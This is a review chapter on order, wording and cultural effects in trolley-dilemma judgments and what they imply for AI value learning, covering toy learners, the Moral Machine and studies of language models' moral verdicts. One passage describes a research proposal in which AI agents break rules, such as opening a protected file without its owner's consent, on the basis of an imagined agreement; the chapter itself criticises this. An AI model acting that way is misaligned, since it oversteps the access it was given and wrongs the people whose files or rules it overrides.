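In experiments, the order of cases, their wording and people's culture all affect moral judgments. If people apply settled principles, their verdict on a case should not depend on which case they read just before it, or on whether the outcome is described as lives saved or lives lost. Where they grew up might matter, but a theory should be able to explain how. Some of these effects are consistent enough to be evidence about how people represent a case, while others are hard to reconcile with any theory.

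### Footbridge before Switch

In *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, Wiegmann and Waldmann asked 172 people to judge versions of Switch and Footbridge in which the sacrifice saves three lives. On a scale from 1 (certainly should not act) to 6 (certainly should), Switch averaged 4.40 when people judged it first and 3.51 when they judged it after Footbridge. Footbridge averaged about 2.4 in either position. If people merely wanted to give both cases the same answer, judging Switch first should also have raised the ratings for Footbridge.

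Wiegmann and Waldmann explain the asymmetry by the causal structure of the two cases. In Switch, turning the trolley saves three people along one path and kills one person along another, so a reader can attend to either path and ignore the other. Footbridge has only one path, and the man's death lies between the push and the rescue, so a reader can consider the killing alone but not the rescue alone. Switch is therefore like an ambiguous drawing that people see one way until a clearer drawing leads them to see it another way.

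The theory sets two conditions for transfer. The second case must contain a path like the one that stood out in the first, and the default verdicts (those people give when judging each case alone) must differ enough to leave room for a change. When Footbridge comes first, it makes killing stand out. Switch has a separate path to a killing, so approval of acting in Switch falls. When Switch comes first, saving stands out, but Footbridge has no separate path to a rescue, so nothing carries over.

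To test this, the researchers wrote a case that reverses Footbridge. Someone can push three people off the track, but the trolley then runs on and kills a person further down. Like the push in Footbridge, this one has a single path, but the rescue comes before the death. The researchers also wrote stories about a fire, a shark and poisonous fumes, each with a one-path and a two-path version. The table gives average ratings on the six-point scale.

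| Cases judged together | Case rated | Judged first | Judged second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch and rescue push | Switch | 4.28 | 4.69 |
| | Rescue push | 4.87 | 4.75 |
| Footbridge and rescue push | Footbridge | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| | Rescue push | 4.27 | 4.34 |
| Fire, shark and fumes | Two-path version | 3.87 | 3.33 |
| | One-path version | 2.60 | 2.69 |
| Switch and Footbridge, saving 1,000 | Switch | 4.94 | 3.66 |
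| | Footbridge | 3.08 | 3.37 |

Approval changed only in the two-path cases. Approval of Switch rose slightly after the rescue push, and the rise was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), but the theory predicts a small rise there because people already approve of both acts. The fire, shark and fumes results are more impressive because a one-path story lowered approval of a two-path story even when one was about a shark and the other about a hospital, so the transfer does not depend on surface resemblance.

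In a last experiment, people rated each act on a scale from 1 (a clear case of killing) to 6 (a clear case of saving). The average rating for Switch fell from 3.95 to 3.13 when it came after Footbridge, while the ratings for Footbridge and the rescue push did not change. This fits the idea that Footbridge changes what people notice in Switch. But people might also call an act killing because they have come to disapprove of it.

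In Loop, the man's body stops the trolley, so his death lies on the only path to the rescue, as in Footbridge. According to the theory, people should then be unable to make the saving stand out, yet in most studies a majority approves of turning the trolley. The theory takes default verdicts as given, but its account of what can stand out seems to imply the wrong verdict here.

### Lingering emotion

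The results only partly support a simpler explanation, that Footbridge upsets people and they are still upset when they reach Switch. This would fit Greene's two-process model and explain why Switch, which upsets people less, has no effect on Footbridge. But if this were the cause, Footbridge should also have lowered approval of the rescue push, and it did not.

Wiegmann and Okan (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, tested the idea more directly by upsetting people in other ways. Some participants first read about Julie and Mark, and others read a news report about a couple who neglected their baby while raising a virtual child in a computer game. Neither story affected ratings of Switch, which averaged about 4.0 with or without a story but 3.3 after Footbridge. In another experiment, participants first read a version of Footbridge in which pushing the man saved nobody. A pointless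 killing should be at least as upsetting as a useful one, but Switch still averaged 4.26 after it, close to the 4.40 it received alone.

That last result is also a problem for the causal theory. A pointless push has a causal path from the act to a death, and people should be able to find that path again in Switch. A defender could reply that the theory covers only dilemmas, and that pushing a man for no benefit is not one. But then what carries over must include the trade between lives as well as the path to the killing.

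In *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023) replicated the basic asymmetry and then tested cases with most of the emotion removed. When a remote-controlled trapdoor replaced the push, the gap between the two cases still depended on their order, but approval of either case alone did not shift significantly, so the evidence is weak. They also tested cases with no human victims, in which a toy train or truck is about to break five teacups. Someone can divert the train towards one cup or stop the truck by throwing a cup at it. When asked whether the person should do it, participants approved less of diverting after they had judged throwing, and more of throwing after they had judged diverting.

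Neither explanation predicts this. Teacups should leave no strong emotion behind, and the thrown cup breaks on the only path to the rescue, so approval of throwing should not have risen. Perhaps people do try to be consistent and will change a verdict they hold weakly, such as one about teacups.

### Philosophers and the wish to be consistent

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman had proposed something similar for human victims in 2012. They argued that people want to treat acts with the same outcomes alike, and follow the stronger intuition when two conflict. Most people feel more strongly about Footbridge than about Switch, so judging Footbridge first leads them to judge Switch similarly, while judging Switch first does little to change their view of Footbridge.

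The cases with 1,000 lives at stake were meant to test this kind of account. Approval of Footbridge rose to near the middle of the scale and approval of Switch moved towards the top, so people should have been surer about Switch. Seeing Footbridge first still lowered approval of Switch, and there was no effect in the other direction. This is good evidence against the idea that middling ratings are just easier to change. It is weaker evidence against Schwitzgebel and Cushman's account, because the average can be near the middle even if a large group feels strongly that the push is wrong. Wiegmann and Okan report that disapproval carried over from one case to the next in almost everyone who expressed it, while approval did not.

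Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found order effects in professional philosophers. According to Mihailov and colleagues, order affected both the philosophers' verdicts on cases and the moral principles they endorsed. In other people, order effects may be reasonable. Someone new to Footbridge may learn from it, for example, that saving more lives does not always justify a killing, and then judge Switch more cautiously. But philosophers have known these cases for years and have little left to learn from reading one first. If they were applying principles they had already settled on, the order should have made no difference. The result suggests that even experts sometimes adjust a principle to fit a verdict they have just given.

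### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known effect of wording comes from a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72% preferred the certain option. Other people read that 400 would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them preferred the certain option, although both versions described the same programmes.

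McDonald, Graves and colleagues combined 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants, in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021). The wording shifted judgments by an average of 0.50 standard deviations when different people read the two versions. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing, and suspiciously many results just passed the usual threshold for significance. When the researchers filled in 93 apparently missing results, the estimate fell to 0.22 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.28). At that size, about 59% of people who read the "saved" wording would lean towards the certain option more than the average reader of the "die" wording does, compared with 50% if wording had no effect.

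The effect was about as large in students as in other people, and it did not depend significantly on whether lives were at stake. But the evidence covers a narrow range of cases. In McDonald and colleagues' comparison of stories, 207 of the 243 effects came from the disease problem or a close variant. They also point out that an average effect could mean either that everyone shifts a little or that a few people shift a lot. Some critics also doubt that the two wordings mean the same thing. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case it would be sensible to choose that programme more often.

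When order had an effect, it was larger than this. Ratings of Switch were about 0.6 standard deviations lower after Footbridge, both in Wiegmann and Waldmann's first experiment and in the replication. There is no obvious reason to treat either influence as morally relevant, so both make a single answer to a single question less trustworthy.

### A shared pattern and different levels

The survey of 42 countries by Awad and colleagues found that people in different countries ranked the trolley cases in the same order but differed in how often they approved of the sacrifices. Averaged across countries, approval was 81% for Switch, 72% for Loop and 51% for Footbridge. The gap between Switch and Loop seemed to be roughly the same everywhere once samples were large, while the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied a good deal. Every participant judged all three cases in random order, so some judged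 Switch straight after Footbridge. This may have made the gaps smaller than if each person had judged only one case.

People approved of more sacrifices in countries where it is easier to form new relationships, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three cases across 23 countries. Awad and colleagues suggest that approving of a sacrifice makes a person look untrustworthy, which is riskier for someone who cannot easily replace her friends. The pattern came mostly from a handful of Asian countries, so it needs testing elsewhere. Offering the website in ten languages improved on the earlier English-language web sample, but participants still chose to take part, and of those who gave their details, three-quarters were men and about three-quarters were under 32.

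*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) examined what explains the pattern by repeating Greene and colleagues' footbridge experiments in 45 countries. The researchers grouped the countries into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters and registered their analysis in advance. Each participant judged a trolley story and a similar speedboat story. The table shows how much personal force lowered approval on a nine-point scale, and how much larger that effect was when the victim was harmed as a means rather than as a side effect.

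| | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect of force** | | | |
| Trolley | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| Speedboat | 1.18 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| **Extra effect when the victim is a means** | | | |
| Trolley | −0.11 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Speedboat | 0.03 | −0.11 | 0.64 |

Force and using the victim as a means each lowered approval in every cluster and both stories. Greene's prototype of violence depends on an extra effect of combining the two, which was clear only in the West. The Eastern and Southern results are inconclusive rather than negative. The researchers had planned for 1,800 people per cluster in this part of the study, but after exclusions they had only 323 in the East and 690 in the South for the trolley story. They excluded 81% of the 27,502 participants, most often for having met such dilemmas before. When they kept everyone, the extra effect appeared in all three clusters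 for the trolley but still only in the West for the speedboat. They found no strong evidence that the extra effect depends on how collectivist a country is.

All these participants had internet access. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports interviews in a Nicaraguan village of about 350 people, using trolley stories and versions in which stampeding cattle threaten five men. Asked what they would do, 94% said they would close a gate to divert the cattle towards one man, and 62% said they would push a man into the cattle's path. In a second study, 120 villagers rated the acts from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Closing the gate averaged 3.68 and pushing 3.44, while the equivalent trolley acts averaged 3.70 and 3.64. Pushing did worse in all these comparisons, but the gap was large when villagers said what they would do about the cattle and small and not significant in the second study's ratings.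 The villagers also rated causing a death no worse than letting one happen. An earlier study of a Maya community in Mexico also found no difference, so the preference for harmful omissions over harmful actions may be less widespread than the dislike of pushing.

### A bias towards doing nothing

A shared pattern with different levels could arise if people have the same values but differ in how ready they are to act. *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* uses a model in which a person keeps sampling the worth of the lives on each side until the evidence reaches one of two thresholds, for acting or for doing nothing. Someone who starts closer to the "do nothing" threshold needs less evidence to leave things alone, even if her values are the same as everyone else's.

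The researchers predicted how British and Chinese students would choose between people such as a nun, a soldier or a thief, and how quickly, from the values that American students had given to such people. The predictions fitted the averages well. In the model, British students started 10% of the way towards doing nothing when one individual was at stake on each side, and showed no clear bias when groups were at stake. Chinese students started 57% of the way towards doing nothing. The model explained 93% of the variation in the Chinese results when it included that bias, and 32% when it did not.

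The model has no moral rules, so the results show that people in different countries can agree about whom to save without sharing a moral grammar. But the model compares only who lives and who dies, much as a global contrast does. The act was the same throughout these experiments, so they cannot explain why people accept flipping a switch but reject pushing someone. A bias towards inaction could explain low approval of both acts, but not the difference between them.

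### Which changes a theory can predict

Defenders of tacit rules can treat a judgment that conflicts with a rule as a performance error only if they specify in advance what interferes with the rule and when. Wiegmann and Waldmann's theory nearly does this for order effects, since it predicts which cases people will judge differently and in which direction their judgments will shift. It also predicts that describing an act as saving lives will raise approval in Switch, where people can attend to the saving by itself, but hardly affect approval in Footbridge. This would be easy to test. The theory gives no basis for a similar prediction about the disease problem, because both wordings describe the same programmes with the same causes.

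Some cultural differences may come from applying similar principles to different facts. The Yali of Papua, in Indonesia, rarely chose to sacrifice one man for five, and the researchers who studied them thought this was largely because they expected the dead man's relatives to take revenge. A villager in Nicaragua approved of saving the five partly because burying five people is a lot of work. A theory based on causal models can explain both judgments, but it could explain almost any judgment if theorists guess people's expectations after seeing their verdicts. To test the theory, researchers would need to ask people what they think will happen next before asking them what is right.

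Noise, unlike bias, has no consistent direction. To measure it, researchers have to ask the same person the same question twice. The Nicaraguan study gives a rough indication of how unstable answers can be. Among 47 villagers who took part in two rounds, usually at least a week apart, the share who would not act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%, a change that no theory of moral rules predicts. Many had a different story the second time, but the researchers assigned the stories at random. They suspected that unrelated interviews just beforehand had affected the answers.

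Consistent answers can be misleading too, because people can pick up a rule during the experiment. Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, told 130 people that kidnappers held two groups and would release whichever one the participant chose. Pictures showed each group as silhouettes inside the spots of a die. The groups were equal in size, but one was spread over more spots. For 30 rounds, feedback after each choice marked the group with fewer spots as "correct" for some participants and the group with more spots as "correct" for others. Participants kept following the rule for 20 more rounds without feedback. Those who had learned to choose fewer spots did so 97% of the time.

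The second experiment in *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, with 240 new participants, made one group of hostages larger than the other in the final rounds. When the larger group had fewer spots, people without training saved it in 89% of choices, compared with 66% for people who had learned to choose the group with more spots. The researchers emphasise that participants mostly saved the larger group even when the rule favoured the smaller one. But half an hour or less of feedback about spots on dice was enough to lead some people to let more hostages die. They may have taken being told "correct" as an instruction from the experimenter rather than as a moral lesson.

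Simple policies might explain the consistent answers in Guzmán and colleagues' war experiment, but people could also have formed these policies during the first few dilemmas instead of holding them before the experiment. Researchers could test this by giving each person one dilemma a week, mixed with unrelated questions, and checking whether the answers are still consistent.

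## Consequences for learning human values

Engineers cannot give an artificial system a complete list of human values to respect, because nobody has one. In value learning, the system instead infers what people value from their judgments, choices or words, so that it can act on those values. It then has to judge cases that were not in its examples, much as a child does.

The inference runs backwards, from verdicts to values. By Bayes' rule,

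P(values | verdicts) ∝ P(verdicts | values) × P(values)

The last term is what the learner assumes about people before it sees any verdicts. The term before it is a theory of how values lead to verdicts, and a learner with the wrong theory will infer the wrong values even from accurate data. For example, if someone won't divert a trolley because she generally prefers not to act, the learner could conclude that she cares little about the five people on the track. The accounts of moral judgment are competing candidates for this theory, so they imply different designs for the learner.

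### What each account asks of a learner

If verdicts follow a compact abstract theory, a learner can generalise from a few cases, provided it has the concepts that the theory uses. It would have to turn a story into an act tree for Mikhail's model, or work out what the agent acts on for the double contrast theory. It would then have little left to learn except how much weight people give each factor. But if one of its concepts is slightly wrong, it will make the same mistake in every case that concept covers.

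If people judge by resemblance to familiar wrongs, or by a learned dislike of particular acts, the learner needs examples from every area where it will act, and it has little basis for extrapolating beyond them. New technology makes possible acts that nobody has been taught to dislike. People may have no settled opinion of these acts for the learner to predict, so it would be safer for it to ask.

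Dyadic morality attributes much moral disagreement to different beliefs about who suffers, so a learner must also model those beliefs. Someone who thinks that eating chicken after a funeral condemns the dead man's soul may care about suffering as much as someone who sees no harm in the meal. A learner that recorded only their verdicts would infer that they had different values.

If people mostly find reasons after reaching a verdict, their explanations are weak evidence of what produced it. A system trained only on justifications would learn little about the distinction between means and side effects, which most people in Cushman and colleagues' study could not state. But in Haidt's model, the reasons people give change other people's minds. Records of arguments, with each person's verdict before and after, could therefore show which considerations change people's verdicts. The system would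 still have to separate the effect of an argument from the effect of who made it, since people may adopt a verdict just because a friend holds it.

### Three learners and two cases

A small example shows how much depends on the learner's concepts. Three learners receive the usual approval rates, about 80% for Switch and about 50% for Footbridge. Each adds up a score x for an act and predicts that a proportion 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) of people will approve.

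The first learner considers only the number of lives saved. The two cases look identical to it, so the best it can do is predict 65% for both. The second also registers whether the agent pushes someone, and it fits both cases exactly with

x = 0.35 × (net lives saved) − 1.39 × (pushing)

where pushing is 1 or 0. The third uses the two causal contrasts. It sets G to +1 if the global contrast favours acting and −1 if it counts against acting, does the same with L for the local contrast, and also fits both cases exactly:

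x = 0.69G + 0.69L

In a case new to the learners, an employee can use a remote control to move a train with one passenger into the path of the runaway trolley. This would save the five but kill the passenger. The table gives the learners' predictions for this case and two others.

| Case | Lives saved | Lives saved and pushing | Two causal contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch (used for fitting) | 65% | 80% | 80% |
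| Footbridge (used for fitting) | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| Victim's train moved by remote control | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| Loop | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Man dropped through a trapdoor | 65% | 80% | 50% |

Only the third learner predicts that people will object to the remote control as much as to the push. The closest experimental result supports this prediction. Students in Waldmann and Dieterich's experiment rated using a truck to shunt a small bus in front of a train about a point lower, on a six-point scale, than redirecting the train into that bus. The second learner could have predicted this too if its designer had counted a truck pushing cars as pushing. A remote control involves no push of any kind, so the two learners' predictions clearly differ in that case.

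Like the double contrast theory, the third learner cannot distinguish the trapdoor from the push. A better learner would use lives saved, pushing and the local contrast together. It could not learn the weights from Switch and Footbridge alone, however many people judged them, because in those two cases the agent pushes someone exactly when he acts on a victim. Verdicts on a single trapdoor case would separate the two factors, so for this kind of learning, choosing cases well matters more than collecting many verdicts.

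### Learning how much other people count

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, designed a learner for a different moral question, which is how much weight a person gives to the welfare of others. In their model, person i values an outcome s at

U(s) = (1 − γ)Rᵢ(s) + γ Σⱼ αᵢⱼRⱼ(s)

Here R is how well each person fares, γ is how much i cares about others compared with herself, and αᵢⱼ is the weight she gives to person j. Among 20 people there are 380 such weights, and every newcomer adds more. The model therefore derives them from a few principles:

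αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σₚ wₚfₚ(i, j)

Each f is 1 if a certain relationship holds between the two people and 0 otherwise. The relationships include being kin, belonging to the same group, being fellow humans and having helped each other. Each w is the weight person i gives to one of these relationships, and φ covers any personal feeling the principles leave out.

Suppose Ana's weights are 0.4 for kin, 0.2 for her own group and 0.1 for people in general. Her sister then counts for 0.7, the sum of all three, and a stranger from another group counts for 0.1. Ana would rather spare her sister a loss of 10, which has a weighted value of 7, than spare 60 such strangers a loss of 1 each, which has a weighted value of 6. A learner with these three weights can predict this without having seen her choose between those people. It can also use one person's weights to estimate another's, because the model assumes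 that members of a group have similar weights.

In simulations with 20 artificial people, the learner observed 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, mostly by its own kin and group. It quickly inferred their weights but remained uncertain about the other group's. This weakness is realistic because a system that learns mainly from one population can be accurate about that population and wrong about everyone else. The simulated decisions were generated from weighted principles of the kind the learner was designed to infer, so the results show that such a theory would be learnable, but not that people have one.

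*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies the same approach to real verdicts from the Moral Machine, a website where people decide whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve. Each choice kills different characters. The model represents each character by features such as young, old, female or doctor, gives each feature a weight, and adds up the weights on each side. It also assumes that a person's weights resemble those of her group.

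The researchers fitted the model to eight of each person's verdicts and predicted the other five. They used data from 10,000 people but fitted the model to groups of four to 128 at a time. Its predictions improved as the group grew and were better than those of a model that treated each person separately. Using features instead of a separate value for every character also helped. People are evidently similar enough, and their verdicts systematic enough, for a learner to benefit from assuming both.

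Kim and colleagues also found that 1,727 American respondents took longer over dilemmas for which the model's predictions were less certain. They took this as evidence that the model describes how people think. The evidence is weak, because any model that predicts choices well will give uncertain predictions for dilemmas that people find hard.

Neither model can learn why people object to the push in Footbridge. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model evaluates only how people fare in the end. In the Moral Machine, the thing acted on is always the car, so the local and global contrasts are always the same. Millions more verdicts of this kind would improve estimates of how much people value a doctor or a child, but could not show whether people care how the harm comes about.

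### Learning from similarity

A learner can also generalise without principles, by assuming that similar acts deserve similar verdicts. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether this works better when the learner and the person agree about which acts are similar. With only one known act, the learner predicts a new act's score by multiplying the known act's score by the similarity between the two. If stealing sweets scores −30 and the learner rates stealing a bicycle as 0.8 similar, it predicts −24 for the bicycle. A learner that rates the similarity at only 0.1 predicts −3, and may find out how bad people consider the act only by doing it.

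The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of acts, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and collected people's ratings of how moral each act was and how similar the acts were to each other. An artificial agent then spent 1,000 rounds choosing among 25 of the acts and learning from their scores. Afterwards, it had to choose among the other 25 without feedback. The agent used similarity ratings from one of several language models, whose ratings matched people's to different degrees.

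Agents whose similarities were closer to people's chose better acts in both phases and fewer immoral ones while learning. The researchers also ran more than 2,300 simulations in which they corrupted the similarities. Agents whose similarities were closer to the true ones tended to have higher average scores (correlations between 0.65 and 0.75) and to choose fewer immoral acts (correlations between −0.70 and −0.80). When the similarities were bad enough, the agent did worse than one that used none.

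Two further tests make it less likely that the more human-like language models were simply better in every way. In the first, gradually moving each model's similarities towards people's improved the results for every model. In the second, the agent had to learn the number of characters in each description, which is unrelated to values, and human similarities were not the best guide. The approach also worked for most of the ten values that the researchers tested, though not for predicting how difficult people would find an unfamiliar act.

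Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations helpful but not sufficient. When nine chatbots did the task directly, they chose so few immoral acts that similarity made little difference, with correlations of only 0.10 and −0.16. The 50 acts were also short and mostly ordinary, and no two differed only in causal structure. Still, the agent judged 25 new acts fairly well by resemblance alone, so success on new cases does not by itself show that a learner, or a person, has an abstract moral theory. A harder test would be to ask people whether the remote-control case seems more like Switch or Footbridge, and check whether their answers predict their verdicts.

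### Whether language models weigh the same factors

Language models learn from text and then from human feedback. They could pick up the patterns in people's moral verdicts this way, even though nobody gives them a theory of moral judgment. Nie, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *MoCa* (2023) with 62 moral stories from earlier psychological papers, including Waldmann and Dieterich's. They asked 25 people about each story, marked which factors it contained, and compared people's verdicts with those of models available at the time.

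GPT-4 did best, matching people's answer of yes, no or "ambiguous" for 41.9% of the 62 stories. Answering "ambiguous" every time would have scored 46.8%, because people were divided on 29 of the stories. GPT-4 did better at telling acts that people clearly permitted from acts they clearly rejected. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly about 74% of the time.

The researchers then estimated how much each factor changed the chance that a model would answer yes. No model was clearly more permissive when harm was a side effect rather than a means, or when the action was directed at the threat rather than the victim. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 were, like people, less permissive of personal force. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude were much more permissive when the victim would have come to harm anyway. With only 62 stories, the study could easily have missed a modest effect,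 and using harm as a means has only a modest effect on people's judgments too when there is no contact.

Recognising that a harm is a means is a separate ability from giving that fact the weight people give it. An older model, given a few examples, correctly labelled the moral factors in the stories 70.9% of the time, so an inability to recognise those factors does not fully explain why the models failed.

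Nie and colleagues also asked four models to explain 80 of the answers that had differed from people's. The smallest model often got the facts of the story wrong, while GPT-4 never did. In their accurate explanations, the larger models seemed to apply fixed principles whatever the circumstances, and often recommended doing nothing. But research on people's justifications shows that an explanation can describe a story correctly without giving the real reason for the answer. A stricter check would be to change the fact cited in the explanation and see whether the verdict changes too.

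All of these models are now several generations old. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models agree more closely with human preferences in the Moral Machine. The improvement follows a power law and remains after controlling for model family and reasoning ability. This is good evidence that models learn whom people would rather save, but not that they learn how people judge means or victims.

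More reasoning does not seem to bring models into agreement. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) collected 3,780 answers, with justifications, to 27 versions of the trolley problem. Prompting models to reason explicitly often made them more decisive and increased the disagreement between them. If models were reasoning toward a shared human standard, their answers should have moved closer together.

Current models also respond to factors that should not matter. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes an experiment that induced emotions in seven models before they judged everyday claims and acts. Positive emotions made the models' ratings more lenient, and negative ones made them harsher. This reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgments. The more capable models shifted less. Unrelated disgust has almost no effect on people's moral judgments. The effect sizes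 are not directly comparable because the measures differ, but models may have exaggerated a link between emotion and moral judgment that is common in writing, where angry narrators usually condemn someone.

Omissions raise a similar concern. An earlier paper's title reports that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions. One such bias is omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions. It is easily confused with a habit of saying no. For example, a model that answers "no" 70% of the time to any moral question will seem to favour inaction when asked whether one may divert the trolley, but action when asked whether one may leave it alone. *OMIT the Action* (2026) therefore sets out to measure omission bias in a way that does not depend on how the question is framed. The CNI model separates people's preference for inaction from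 their other motives for much the same reason.

The most direct test of current models would use closely matched pairs of stories, such as Cushman and colleagues' boxcar cases. Researchers would have to write new pairs, because the original stories and people's responses to them are widely available online and a model could reproduce the human pattern from memory.

### Agreement as a target

Levine and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial systems should look for arrangements that everyone affected would accept, rather than aim at people's verdicts. The systems would use the same shortcuts that resource-rational contractualism attributes to people. On this view, training on human feedback is a form of following precedent, because the system gives whichever judgment best fits the cases it has seen.

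One advantage is that a system would learn what a rule is for. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after ten o'clock. A police officer who hears a New Year's Eve party will reasonably enforce the ban, but a system told that all the neighbours have agreed to the party could recognise an exception. The same idea implies that personal assistants should follow their users' values only as far as other people could accept.

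The researchers tested the idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the colleague who owns it cannot be reached. In half of them, breaking a rule would benefit everyone, including the person whom the rule protects. In the other half, only the rule-breaker would gain, and only a little. Models told to follow rules did well on the second kind of case and badly on the first. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the longest answers. Telling models to choose the method themselves gave high accuracy with less text, and it helped the smallest model most.

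This shows that models can follow the procedure, but it is weak evidence that they should. The researchers wrote the cases and set the correct answers by asking what a negotiation would recommend, so simulating a negotiation was bound to do well. They acknowledge that the method needs testing on a wider range of cases. Systems could also share people's tendency to imagine bargains that suit them. A system that opened private files on the basis of an imagined bargain could wrong many owners.

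Other contractualists would dispute Levine and colleagues' use of Nash's product of gains. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is permissible if it fits principles nobody could reasonably reject. The paper's proposed system would compare one person's objection with another's and never add them together.

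The two designs can lead to different choices. Suppose a household of five can adopt plan X, which gives four people a gain of 4 and the fifth a gain of 1, or plan Y, which gives everyone 3. The product of the gains is 256 for X and 243 for Y, so the first design picks X. But the fifth person gets 2 less under X than under Y, while the others get only 1 less under Y than under X. If the size of a loss measures the strength of an objection, the second design picks Y. Only the first design is sensitive to how many people benefit. If three people gained more under X instead of four, the products would be 64 and 81, and the first design would also pick Y.

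Switch is a difficult case for both. The person on the side track will die if the bystander turns the trolley, so he would not agree to it, and his objection is as strong as any one of the five's. A contractualist can answer that people should make the agreement beforehand, without knowing who will stand where. Six people with an equal chance of each position would cut their risk of death from five in six to one in six by agreeing that bystanders should turn the trolley. But they would reduce their risk just as much by agreeing that bystanders should push the man in Footbridge. A system that reasoned this way would therefore treat the two cases alike, although most people judge them differently.

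Lloyd's objection about animals and future generations applies to the machine version too. Levine and colleagues accept that designers might choose a different ideal, such as overall welfare, and still approximate it with little computation.

### Copying a verdict or endorsing it

The learner with two causal contrasts predicts the remote-control case best because it reproduces what Waldmann and Dieterich called intervention myopia. This is useful if the system only has to predict what people will say, but a system that also acts on its predictions may give less weight to five deaths just because they are in the background.

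Kanwal and colleagues give a general reason not to copy this. They argue that human morality reflects limited time, information and mental capacity, so a system that imitates human judgments will inherit those limits. They measure the breadth of a moral representation by counting the parties it includes and the links between them. Someone who considers only the man on the bridge has a breadth of 1. Adding the five workers as a single group, and the link between his fate and theirs, raises it to 3. People can manage that breadth, so saving effort is a poor reason to neglect the five, especially for a machine.

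But calling the neglect an error assumes a standard of correct judgment. Kanwal and colleagues use a fixed measure of welfare as that standard, without arguing for any particular values. If the low rating instead comes from respect for the victim's rights, it is not an error. The existing experiments do not show which explanation is correct.

How people judge both kinds of case together also doesn't settle whether the myopia is an error. In Waldmann and Dieterich's pilot work, the difference disappeared when the same people judged both versions, which suggests that they did not think it should matter. But between Switch and Footbridge, only disapproval carries over from one case to the other. A system that "corrected" the myopia by approving of both acts would therefore shift its judgments in the opposite direction from the people it was learning from.

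Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat inferring someone's values and adopting them as separate steps. In their model, a learner adopts values partly by moving its own values closer to those of the people it cares about. It also revises its principles when they conflict with its feelings about particular individuals, as May describes in the change in American attitudes to gay people. The first process alone only averages the values already present in a society. A system that only copied values would have the same limitation, and would keep giving the moral verdicts of the period its training data came from.

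Designers could ask people whether they endorse a factor. For example, they could show people two cases that differ only in whether the agent acts on the threat or on the victim, point out the difference, and ask whether it ought to matter. Some people might say it should not, as some of Cushman and colleagues' participants said about physical contact. Because people can also be led to defend views they never held, the designers would need to ask more than once and vary the order of the cases. They would also need to find out whether describing the five people more fully makes respondents more willing to move the victim.

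If it does, and people also say the difference shouldn't matter, there is a strong case for leaving it out of the system's own decisions. If people defend the difference by citing the victim's rights, the system should respect it for that reason. In the meantime, the system can use the local contrast to predict which acts people will object to, without using it to decide how much the five lives are worth.
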